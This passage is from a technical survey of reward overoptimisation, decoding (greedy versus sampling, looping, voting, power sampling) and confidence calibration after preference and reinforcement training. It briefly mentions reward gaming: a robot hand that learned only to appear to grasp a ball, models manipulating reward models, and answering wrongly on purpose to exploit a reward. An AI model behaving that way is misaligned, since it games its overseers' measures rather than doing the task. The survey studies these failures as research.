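None of the runs that trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus beat the starting model, even at a twentieth of the original learning rate. With a KL penalty, the same model did well at the original rate in the same number of steps. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised and fell in the successful ones, so high entropy did not indicate a safe run. A likely reason the bonus failed is that, unlike the KL penalty, it encourages improbable text, where a reward model is least reliable.

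The KL penalty also needed tuning. Çağatan and Akgün compared two penalised runs that differed only in β, and one succeeded while the other overoptimised. They also found that a KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. With the entropy bonus, the 1-billion and 2.8-billion models ended at almost the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the two model sizes peaked at almost the same divergence.

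### What a gold model can stand for

Researchers can use a gold model to measure how much is lost when a smaller model learns a reward from limited data and a search then exploits the smaller model's mistakes. Because the gold score is easy to compute, they can measure it thousands of times and vary one factor at a time. The gold score does not measure the difference between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. They give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

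The gold model and its proxies may also make the same mistakes, especially if they have similar architectures and training data. If both overrate long answers, longer answers raise both scores and look like real progress. Because the gold model is itself a trained network, its scores may also become unreliable on the extreme outputs that heavy optimisation produces.

Grading against an answer key avoids shared mistakes, but a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning can still get full credit. Huang, Block and colleagues expect that checking whole proofs would reveal larger differences between best-of-N and their remedy.

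Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can. Most of the later trials used language models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they do not test this either.

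## Experiments: always emitting the most likely token

Even if training reaches the tilted distribution exactly, greedy decoding may not return the response with the highest reward. The tilted distribution gives each response a log-probability of log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, minus a constant. Applying a sampling temperature T to whole responses divides this sum by T, so as T goes to zero the model always gives the response with the largest

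log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β.

T scales the reference and reward terms equally, so the reference model has as much influence at T = 0 as at T = 1. Only a lower β increases the weight of the reward relative to the reference model.

In the original A–D example, greedy decoding gives A at any β above the threshold of about 0.17 worked out earlier, including β = 1, and C at any β below it. At β = 0.17, just above the threshold, sampling gives A 39% of the time, C 38% and B 23%, for an average proxy reward of 1.08. Greedy decoding gives A every time, so the reward falls to 1.00.

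If A, B and C tie for the highest reward, greedy decoding gives A at every β. Even if training perfectly preserved the variety of correct answers, users would see only one of them.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest sequence

Real decoders apply T to one token at a time, which can lead to a different response again. The table uses the earlier model, in which token X leads to ten equally likely endings and token Y to one. It compares applying T = 0.5 to each token with squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them to sum to one.

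| | Original model | T = 0.5 for each token | Whole responses squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with X | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| Starts with Y | 40% | 31% | 82% |

Further sharpening takes X to 100% in the first case and Y to 100% in the second. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows where the difference comes from. With α = 1/T, sampling token by token gives a response the probability

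p(y)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · …),

where each Z is the sum of the next-token probabilities raised to the power α. Sharpening whole responses divides by one constant instead. In the example, Z is 0.1 after X and 1 after Y, so the token-by-token method favours each X response by a factor of ten. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent.

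The same problem affects penalised policies. Suppose the Y response has reward r and the X responses have reward 0. The Y response maximises log π_ref + r/β even when r is 0, but greedy decoding starts with Y only when r/β exceeds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

### Repetitive text and empty translations

Well before the current reasoning models, researchers knew that likelihood was a poor guide to quality. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with drawing wide attention to "neural text degeneration". Models tended to produce generic and repetitive text when they sampled at low temperatures or used beam search, which extends several high-probability drafts in parallel. Larger models and better instruction data later reduced the repetition.

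Searching more thoroughly for the most likely text can make the output worse. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for a translation model's most likely output and found that it was an empty string for more than half of the sentences. This happens because a translation's total probability shrinks as it gets longer. A 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of 0.0008, so an empty string with a probability of 0.001 is more likely.

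Eikema and Aziz argued in 2020 that the fault lay in searching for the single likeliest translation, and that a decoder should use the whole distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the objection in terms of decision theory: choosing the likeliest text is optimal only if every text other than the exact right one is equally worthless. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead chooses the candidate y with the largest

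Σ π(y′) · u(y, y′),

where u measures how similar two texts are, and samples from the model stand in for the full sum. Suppose a model gives four near-identical correct translations 15% each, a wrong one 20%, and unrelated texts the rest. The wrong translation is the likeliest single text, but each correct one resembles about 60% of the samples, so minimum Bayes risk decoding picks a correct one.

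### Greedy decoding against sampling

On long reasoning tasks, greedy decoding now often does much worse than sampling. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared the two using open reasoning models on competition mathematics. They used top-p sampling, which here draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison with a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *Scrouting* (2026) tested a model that searches a code repository for the files a coding agent needs.

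| Test | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Roush and colleagues: six models, AIME and HMMT | 30.6% | 42.4% (T = 0.6) |
| Roush and colleagues: four models, AIME and the hardest MATH-500 problems | 42.1% | 57.2% (T = 0.6) |
| *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*: MATH-500 | 70% | 84.3% (T = 0.6) |
| *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*: AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 32.5% (T = 0.6) |
| *Scrouting*: finding the right files | 11.0% | 30.6% (T = 0.9) |

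The greedy AIME 2024 score is only four problems out of 30, but larger tests show the same pattern. In Roush and colleagues' mathematics tests, 50–61% of greedy responses ended in a loop. The file searcher failed in a different way, declaring a result on only 21% of tasks under greedy decoding, compared with 72% when sampled. The results it did declare had somewhat higher recall under greedy decoding (0.52 against 0.43).

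Greedy decoding carries little or no penalty on shorter tasks. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) ran five instruction-tuned models on MATH-500 and measured how much step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy. Switching from greedy decoding to T = 0.7 changed that improvement by −0.2 points on one baseline and −0.7 on another, and both intervals included zero. On questions about charts, *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports gains of 0.55 to 0.72 points from a greedy method for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. The method probably still samples part of the output, because its score varied with the sampler paired with it.

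A greedy choice can also help at individual steps. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) took the top token where the model's confidence was below 0.3 and sampled elsewhere. This raised scores by up to 3.2 points, with smaller effects on larger models. At an uncertain step, many poor tokens share the remaining probability, and sampling often lands on one of them.

Too much randomness lowers scores more than too little. On the mathematics tests run by Roush and colleagues, top-p sampling at T = 1.3 scored 27.4% and 39.2%, below greedy decoding, although they call greedy decoding the worst option. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) raised T from 0.7 to 1.3 in thirteen models without cutting off unlikely tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10.

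For open-ended requests, the evidence is thinner and mostly concerns low temperatures above zero. Karan and Du compared T = 1 with T = 0.25 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges answers to everyday requests. The lower temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 5.3 but raised Phi-3.5-mini's from 14.8 to 18.2. In a stress test, Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000-token texts. With five sampling rules at T = 1, the texts ended in loops 95–100% of the time, about as often as with greedy decoding, compared with 41% when sampling from all tokens. A repetition penalty cut the five rules' loop rates to 27–38% but changed the quality score by at most 0.2 points out of ten, so the loops were only part of what was wrong with the text.

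### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues generated 20 responses to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem at six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of responses looped for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it learned from, looped in 4%. Harder problems also caused more loops. At T = 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

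A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. They reproduced one such error by training small transformers to find a path through a graph with five branches. In the training data, the path took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely single move, even though the model puts 70% of its probability on going forward, so greedy decoding returns to the start repeatedly. The equivalent in a mathematical solution is restating a known fact when the next step is hard to find.

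In another kind of loop, a model makes the same mistake each time it reaches a similar point. Small errors can make it slightly favor one of several equally good moves, and greedy decoding then picks that move every time. Repetition also raises the probability the model assigns to further repetition.

Raising T lets the model leave the loop but does not teach it which branch is correct. In the graph experiment, accuracy rose from below chance at T = 0 to only about chance at higher temperatures, unless the training data also included some wrong branches. The student models still wrote longer responses than their teacher after the loops had largely disappeared. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend T between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

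### Voting over several answers

Self-consistency, or majority voting, samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. It applies the idea behind minimum Bayes risk decoding, with similarity equal to 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. The best-known early result is for Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports 56.5% accuracy with a single line of reasoning and 74.4% with 40 votes.

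Voting also takes a hard maximum, but over final answers instead of tokens. If 30% of samples are right, a large vote almost always succeeds when the wrong answers are scattered, but almost always fails when 40% of samples agree on one wrong answer. In the second case, a single sample would still be right 30% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of voting, but this holds only when the most common answer tends to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that voting lowered the chance of success on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions. These figures count questions, so they do not show how much average accuracy changed.

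Recent models have fewer errors left for voting to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers this poor value for 15 times the cost, but it removed four fifths of the errors. With 20 samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, or one question in a test of 250.

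*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning from that of a better model by switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight samples still removed a quarter of the errors from both reasoning and non-reasoning models, although it should be less useful when wrong votes are less spread out. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points from voting, against 3.5 for the others, because they made fewer errors to begin with.

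Althoubi's baseline is one sampled answer, and Loo does not say whether the single answers were decoded greedily. So neither study measures how much of voting's advantage over greedy decoding comes from the vote and how much comes from avoiding loops.

### Sharpening whole responses

If choosing the most likely token is short-sighted, sampling whole responses from the sharpened distribution should do better. Karan and Du tried this with α = 4, which raises each response's probability to the fourth power. Their method, power sampling, writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the rewrite by a rule that favours more likely text, and repeats the rewriting step several times before starting the next block.

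Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% on MATH-500 when sampled at T = 1, 62.8% at T = 0.25, and 70.6% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems brought it to 74.0%. On HumanEval, a programming test, power sampling scored 62.2% and the reinforcement-learning model scored 56.1%. Power sampling needed no reward or training, but Karan and Du estimate that it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

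In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute the explanation for these gains. They argue that practical samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution and only search for likely text. To test this, they generated 16 drafts in parallel at T = 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, kept and copied the four most likely. They also fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution directly. The table compares both methods with Power-SMC, a faster form of power sampling, on MATH-500.

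| | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power-SMC | Keep likeliest drafts | Fine-tuned to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 43.6% |

Keeping the most likely drafts did nearly as well as Power-SMC, and for Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary low-temperature sampling gave three quarters of Power-SMC's gain. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B degenerated into answers that were too short, a milder form of the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found. Power-SMC avoids this because it never reaches its target distribution. A strong tendency to write answers of a reasonable length probably protected the instruction-tuned models.

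Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards mild sharpening (α = 1.5) improved pass@k at large k, so it did not reduce the range of problems the model could solve. Stronger sharpening lowered pass@k at large k.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes T irrelevant

As β falls, changing T has less effect. In the A–D example at β = 0.01, sampling already gives C almost every time, so greedy decoding makes no visible difference. Reinforcement learning with little or no penalty should likewise make a model less sensitive to T.

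Within a moderate range, sampling temperature often has little effect on a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025), which started the dispute over pass@k, found that its trained model performed fairly evenly across temperatures, while the base model got worse above T = 1. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo et al., 2026) varied T from 0.1 to 0.6 and measured success within up to 16 attempts. Higher temperatures helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct but not Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had undergone more reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the Thinking model, the most likely token typically had over 90% of the probability, and the top two together had over 99%.

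Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the difference, because QwQ-32B was also trained with it and still benefited from a higher temperature. Newer models also remain somewhat sensitive to temperature. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning had a pass@256 on AIME problems of 58.3% at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8.

A model that is stable at temperatures between 0.4 and 0.8 may not be stable at zero. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* narrowed the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy by training its model further on eight problems. On MATH-500, greedy accuracy rose from 70% to 81%, while sampled accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81%. On AIME 2024, the gap shrank from 19 points to 7. The training also cut the average MATH-500 response from about 4,800 tokens to 2,000, which leaves less room for repetitive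 loops.

Varying T can also recover some of what reinforcement learning adds. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sampled Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Across all these samples, the model solved about as many AIME 2025 problems at least once as a version trained by reinforcement learning did. Taking more samples at a single temperature was not enough to match the trained version.

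### What a greedy evaluation leaves out

A greedy test records one response per question, so it cannot distinguish a model that gives its answer a probability near 100% from one that gives it only slightly more than the alternatives. If each question has two possible one-token answers, a model that always assigns the right one a probability of 51% scores 100%, while a model that always assigns it 49% scores zero. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) retested 46 tasks on which a Qwen model had succeeded in none of three runs at T = 0 before fine-tuning and in at least two of three afterward. At T = 1, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 54.1% of trials on those tasks.

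Greedy tests miss rare behaviour completely. At β = 1 in the A–D example, the bad response D has a probability of about 2%, but greedy decoding produces only A. A harmful response that occurs once in 1,000 samples would reach about 1,000 people in a million conversations. A tester would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Greedy scores have one advantage for comparing training methods. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that dividing all the logits by the same number never changes the top token. A method that merely makes a model more confident can therefore raise the model's score at a fixed positive T without improving its greedy score.

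Setting T = 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 greedy runs. This happens because computers add with limited precision, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the software may split a long sum differently depending on how many requests the server is processing together. The logits then change slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and every later token depends on the one chosen.

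*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that fluctuations in the top token's probability across hardware set-ups were roughly 5 to 11 times larger in BF16, a common 16-bit format, than in FP16, which stores numbers more precisely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A long response contains many uncertain steps, so it has many chances to diverge.

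Changing the graphics processor, its driver or the software library can also alter the output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that using software to keep the output identical has a drawback.

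## Experiments: confidence and the spread of opinion after training

A calibrated model is correct about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Researchers measure confidence by reading the probabilities of the answer's tokens, asking the model to state a percentage, or sampling many answers and counting how many agree. The theory of the tilted distribution makes predictions about token probabilities and agreement between samples. A stated percentage is part of the text, so training shapes it only to the extent that the reward depends on it.

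### Measuring calibration

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by confidence, often into ten groups, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For example, if 60% of answers are in a group with a gap of 0.20 and the other 40% are in a group with a gap of 0.05, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A reliability plot shows accuracy against confidence for the same groups, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

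| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |
| 40 | 65% | 60% | 0.05 |

This model is right 69% of the time. If it assigned 69% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, AUROC is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for uninformative confidence.

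ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model's confidence is always 100%, its ECE equals its error rate, so its ECE falls as the model gets better at the task, even though its confidence never changes.

### Before and after preference training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that calibration can get worse even when accuracy improves. Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that RLHF models were miscalibrated, and largely corrected this by adjusting the sampling temperature.

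Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why pretrained models start out calibrated. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Moving some probability away from its most probable answers would lower its pretraining loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. The explanation holds only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

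The experiments tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, sampling several answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. The pretrained models had no alignment training, so a vanishing penalty cannot be the only reason that reasoning models are miscalibrated.

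In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, Tülu 3 8B, on 22,267 factual questions at successive stages of its training. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. The shares come from the paper's published counts.

| Stage | Confident answers | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Confident errors |
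|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.8% | 4% | 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8% | 258 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 12% | 621 |
| Verifiable rewards | 28.5% | 13% | 852 |

The number of confident errors grew about 14-fold, because the model was confident four times as often and wrong three times as often when confident. Supervised fine-tuning, which has neither a reward nor a KL penalty, accounts for the first fourfold increase.

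The geometric mean overstates confidence in the whole answer. A four-token answer passes the threshold if its first token has a probability of 0.82 and the rest are certain. The paper's tables also conflict on other models. Pretrained versions are more accurate than instruction-tuned ones in one table and less accurate in another. The trend across the Tülu stages is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

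### What rescaling can repair

Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to its preferred answer on each of a set of two-option questions, but gets only 80% of them right. Setting the temperature to T = 2.5 lowers the 97% to 80% without changing greedy accuracy. A single temperature can correct the probabilities on many different questions only if the model still assigns less probability to doubtful answers than to safe ones. The success of Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment therefore suggests that training rescaled the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

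The penalised optimum has this property. If the reference model is calibrated and the reward is expected accuracy, an answer that is right with probability p, against a single alternative, ends up with log-odds of

log( p/(1 − p) ) + (2p − 1)/β.

At β = 0.1, this raises a true probability of 70% to 99.2% and one of 90% to 99.996%. Both look certain, but rescaling with T = 5 brings them back to about 73% and 88%. At much smaller β, training almost never samples the alternative, so rescaling can recover less.

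Measurements on aligned models show that some information survives, though not always much. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) derived confidence from token entropy and corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to questions with known answers. The corrected confidence was well calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.182 to 0.021. But it was almost useless for choosing which answers to trust. AUROC was only 0.599, and the corrected Brier score was 0.247, compared with 0.25 for always claiming 50%.

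Raising the temperature also cannot supply a fact the model lacks. Huang, Li and colleagues resampled confident errors from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Of these errors, 68% persisted at T = 0.7 and 44% at T = 1, but even at T = 1 the right answer appeared in only 12% of cases.

### Rewards for being right

Training with verifiable rewards gives a purer test, because a 0/1 reward for correctness does not depend on confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. One run used only the correctness reward, and another subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from that reward. Neither run used a KL penalty. The evaluation also included six sets of questions outside the training data.

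| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and calibration became worse. The scores are those of a model that assigns near-certain confidence to every answer. Its ECE exactly matched its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tasks, and its AUROC was 0.50.

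The same model's token probabilities were more informative. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for stated confidence after training with the Brier score, but the ECE of these probabilities was still 0.36. The model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 by the time it writes them.

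*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. The table averages the paper's results on five mathematics tests, and some of these averages differ slightly from the paper's own overall figures. RLCR is the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adds the Brier score.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
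| Before, token probability | 49.0% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Before, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.14 | 0.75 |

GRPO made stated confidence nearly uninformative, but token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, which again points to rescaling. Tian and colleagues had earlier found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in RLHF models. Here it was worse calibrated, both before and after GRPO.

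Ma and colleagues also report a measure restricted to overconfident groups, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while ECE fell. Under their formula, this measure is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but here it does. They probably averaged over only the answers in overconfident groups. If so, the rise means that the remaining overconfident answers had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, not that overconfidence grew overall.

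One explanation for overconfidence relies on a theorem that, without an entropy term, any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response. The theorem's claim is too strong, because at β = 0 every distribution over correct responses is optimal.

### Training stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the scoring rule improved calibration far more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. Weighting this model's votes by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than ordinary majority voting.

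Ma and colleagues object that this training lowers accuracy. In their main comparison, RLCR scores about four points below a GRPO model that doesn't state its confidence. When both models state their confidence, the gap is under one point, much as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. RLCR did better on three of the five tests and worse on the two sets of AIME competition problems, by 7.2 and 4.2 points. On three programming tests, it scored between 1.3 and 5.3 points lower. The training therefore seems to reduce accuracy on hard tasks, but only slightly on easier ones.

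The alternative method rewards correctness only on the reasoning and answer tokens, and calibration only on the tokens that state the confidence. The target for that confidence mixes the correctness of the response with the average accuracy of the group of samples, which is a less noisy estimate of the chance of success. The method reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13.

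Even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can distort calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in a cell experiment. The reward was the log-probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
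| GRPO | 67% | 0.29 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 68% | 0.04 |
| PPO | 67% | 0.04 |

Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.12 higher than the 80% prediction when the event happens and 0.69 lower when it doesn't. The correct prediction therefore scores higher on average, since 0.2 × 0.69 exceeds 0.8 × 0.12. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so the overconfident prediction comes out ahead on average because it scores higher 80% of the time.

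Training is also difficult when a model always claims 95% or more, because it provides no examples of lower confidence to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it samples. The design of the reward also affects whether a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which it cannot.

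### How much the penalty explains

The runs in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had no KL penalty, yet one produced a model with no useful stated confidence and the other produced a well-calibrated one. This suggests that the reward matters more for stated confidence than the missing penalty does. Comparing finished models can't show whether a larger β would protect token probabilities.

One experiment, in *Where to Look* (2026), varies β, but it measures decisions about when to stop, not confidence in answers. A model explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint. Before reinforcement learning, its rate of stopping errors was 2.4%. Training with GRPO raised the rate to 10.9% at β = 0.05 and 23.5% at β = 0.01. Task success fell from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%, respectively, so both measures were worse under the weaker penalty. The theory concerns a different tradeoff, in which reward rises while calibration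 worsens.

The conversation format is a strong competing explanation. Huang, Li and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with their usual chat template and with a bare question.

| Confident errors | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, bare question | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

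They conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the increase. But by their counts, removing the template eliminates 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The comparison is also imperfect because the pretrained models saw two example questions with answers, while the bare-question condition had none. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

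The reward itself can favour confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that raters prefer assertive answers, and many benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. Such a reward would encourage overconfidence at any β, and a small β would give it more influence.

### Changing preference training

DPO tests the theory more directly, because one-sided comparisons push its probability ratios apart without limit at any β. Huang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same data, once with ordinary DPO and once with a cap on βh, the scaled advantage of the preferred response. The cap is at most 3.8 and is lower where the reference model is less certain.

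After one pass, the two versions had almost the same ECE, 0.282 and 0.279. After eight passes, ordinary DPO's ECE had risen to 0.391 and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. The capped version kept its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.332 and 35% fewer confident errors. This supports the prediction about long training. But ECE still rose under the cap, so unlimited growth in the ratios was not the only cause.

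Cal-DPO calibrates the scale of DPO's implicit reward to match the true reward, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish from matching confidence to accuracy. Their method pushes log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for a preferred response and −1/(2β) for a rejected one. This kept preferred responses from becoming less likely during training and improved results on reasoning tests. But the target multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so there is no reason to expect modest confidence.

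Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own coefficient α, improved calibration. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at β = 0.1 and measured the probabilities it gave to the options A to D on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made the model less well calibrated than it was before preference training. Raising α/β soon made calibration better than it was before that training, with similar accuracy.

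For one-token answers, however, sampling the finished DPO model at T = α/β should work about as well, since the optimum is the same. The method is more useful for long responses, where it is not equivalent to changing the sampling temperature.

### Longer answers and the range of opinion

Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO sampled at higher temperatures on ordinary chat requests. They paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety, including how far responses disagreed in their logic. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than plain temperature scaling in all nine pairings. In six of them, it beat every sampling method tested, including those that cut off unlikely tokens. DPO output became mostly nonsense above T = 1.5 without such cut-offs, while Soft Preference Learning's output remained mostly intelligible even at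 α/β = 11.

The extra variety also helped with repeated attempts at hard problems. On the hardest group of GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning's success rate within 128 samples was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than temperature-scaled DPO's. Soft Preference Learning matched DPO's 128-sample result with 84 samples. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

This is the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k. If the chance of solving a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, the chance of solving it within 128 attempts rises from 12% to 72%. A drop from 60% to 40% per attempt on an easy problem matters only to someone who makes one or a few attempts.

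A model can give varied answers without representing opinion accurately. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. If the rewards reproduce these shares and the reference model gives the four options equal probability, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the higher minimum wage a probability of 99.996%. Sampling among the four option letters at T = 10 recovers the survey shares exactly, so here too the information is rescaled rather than lost.

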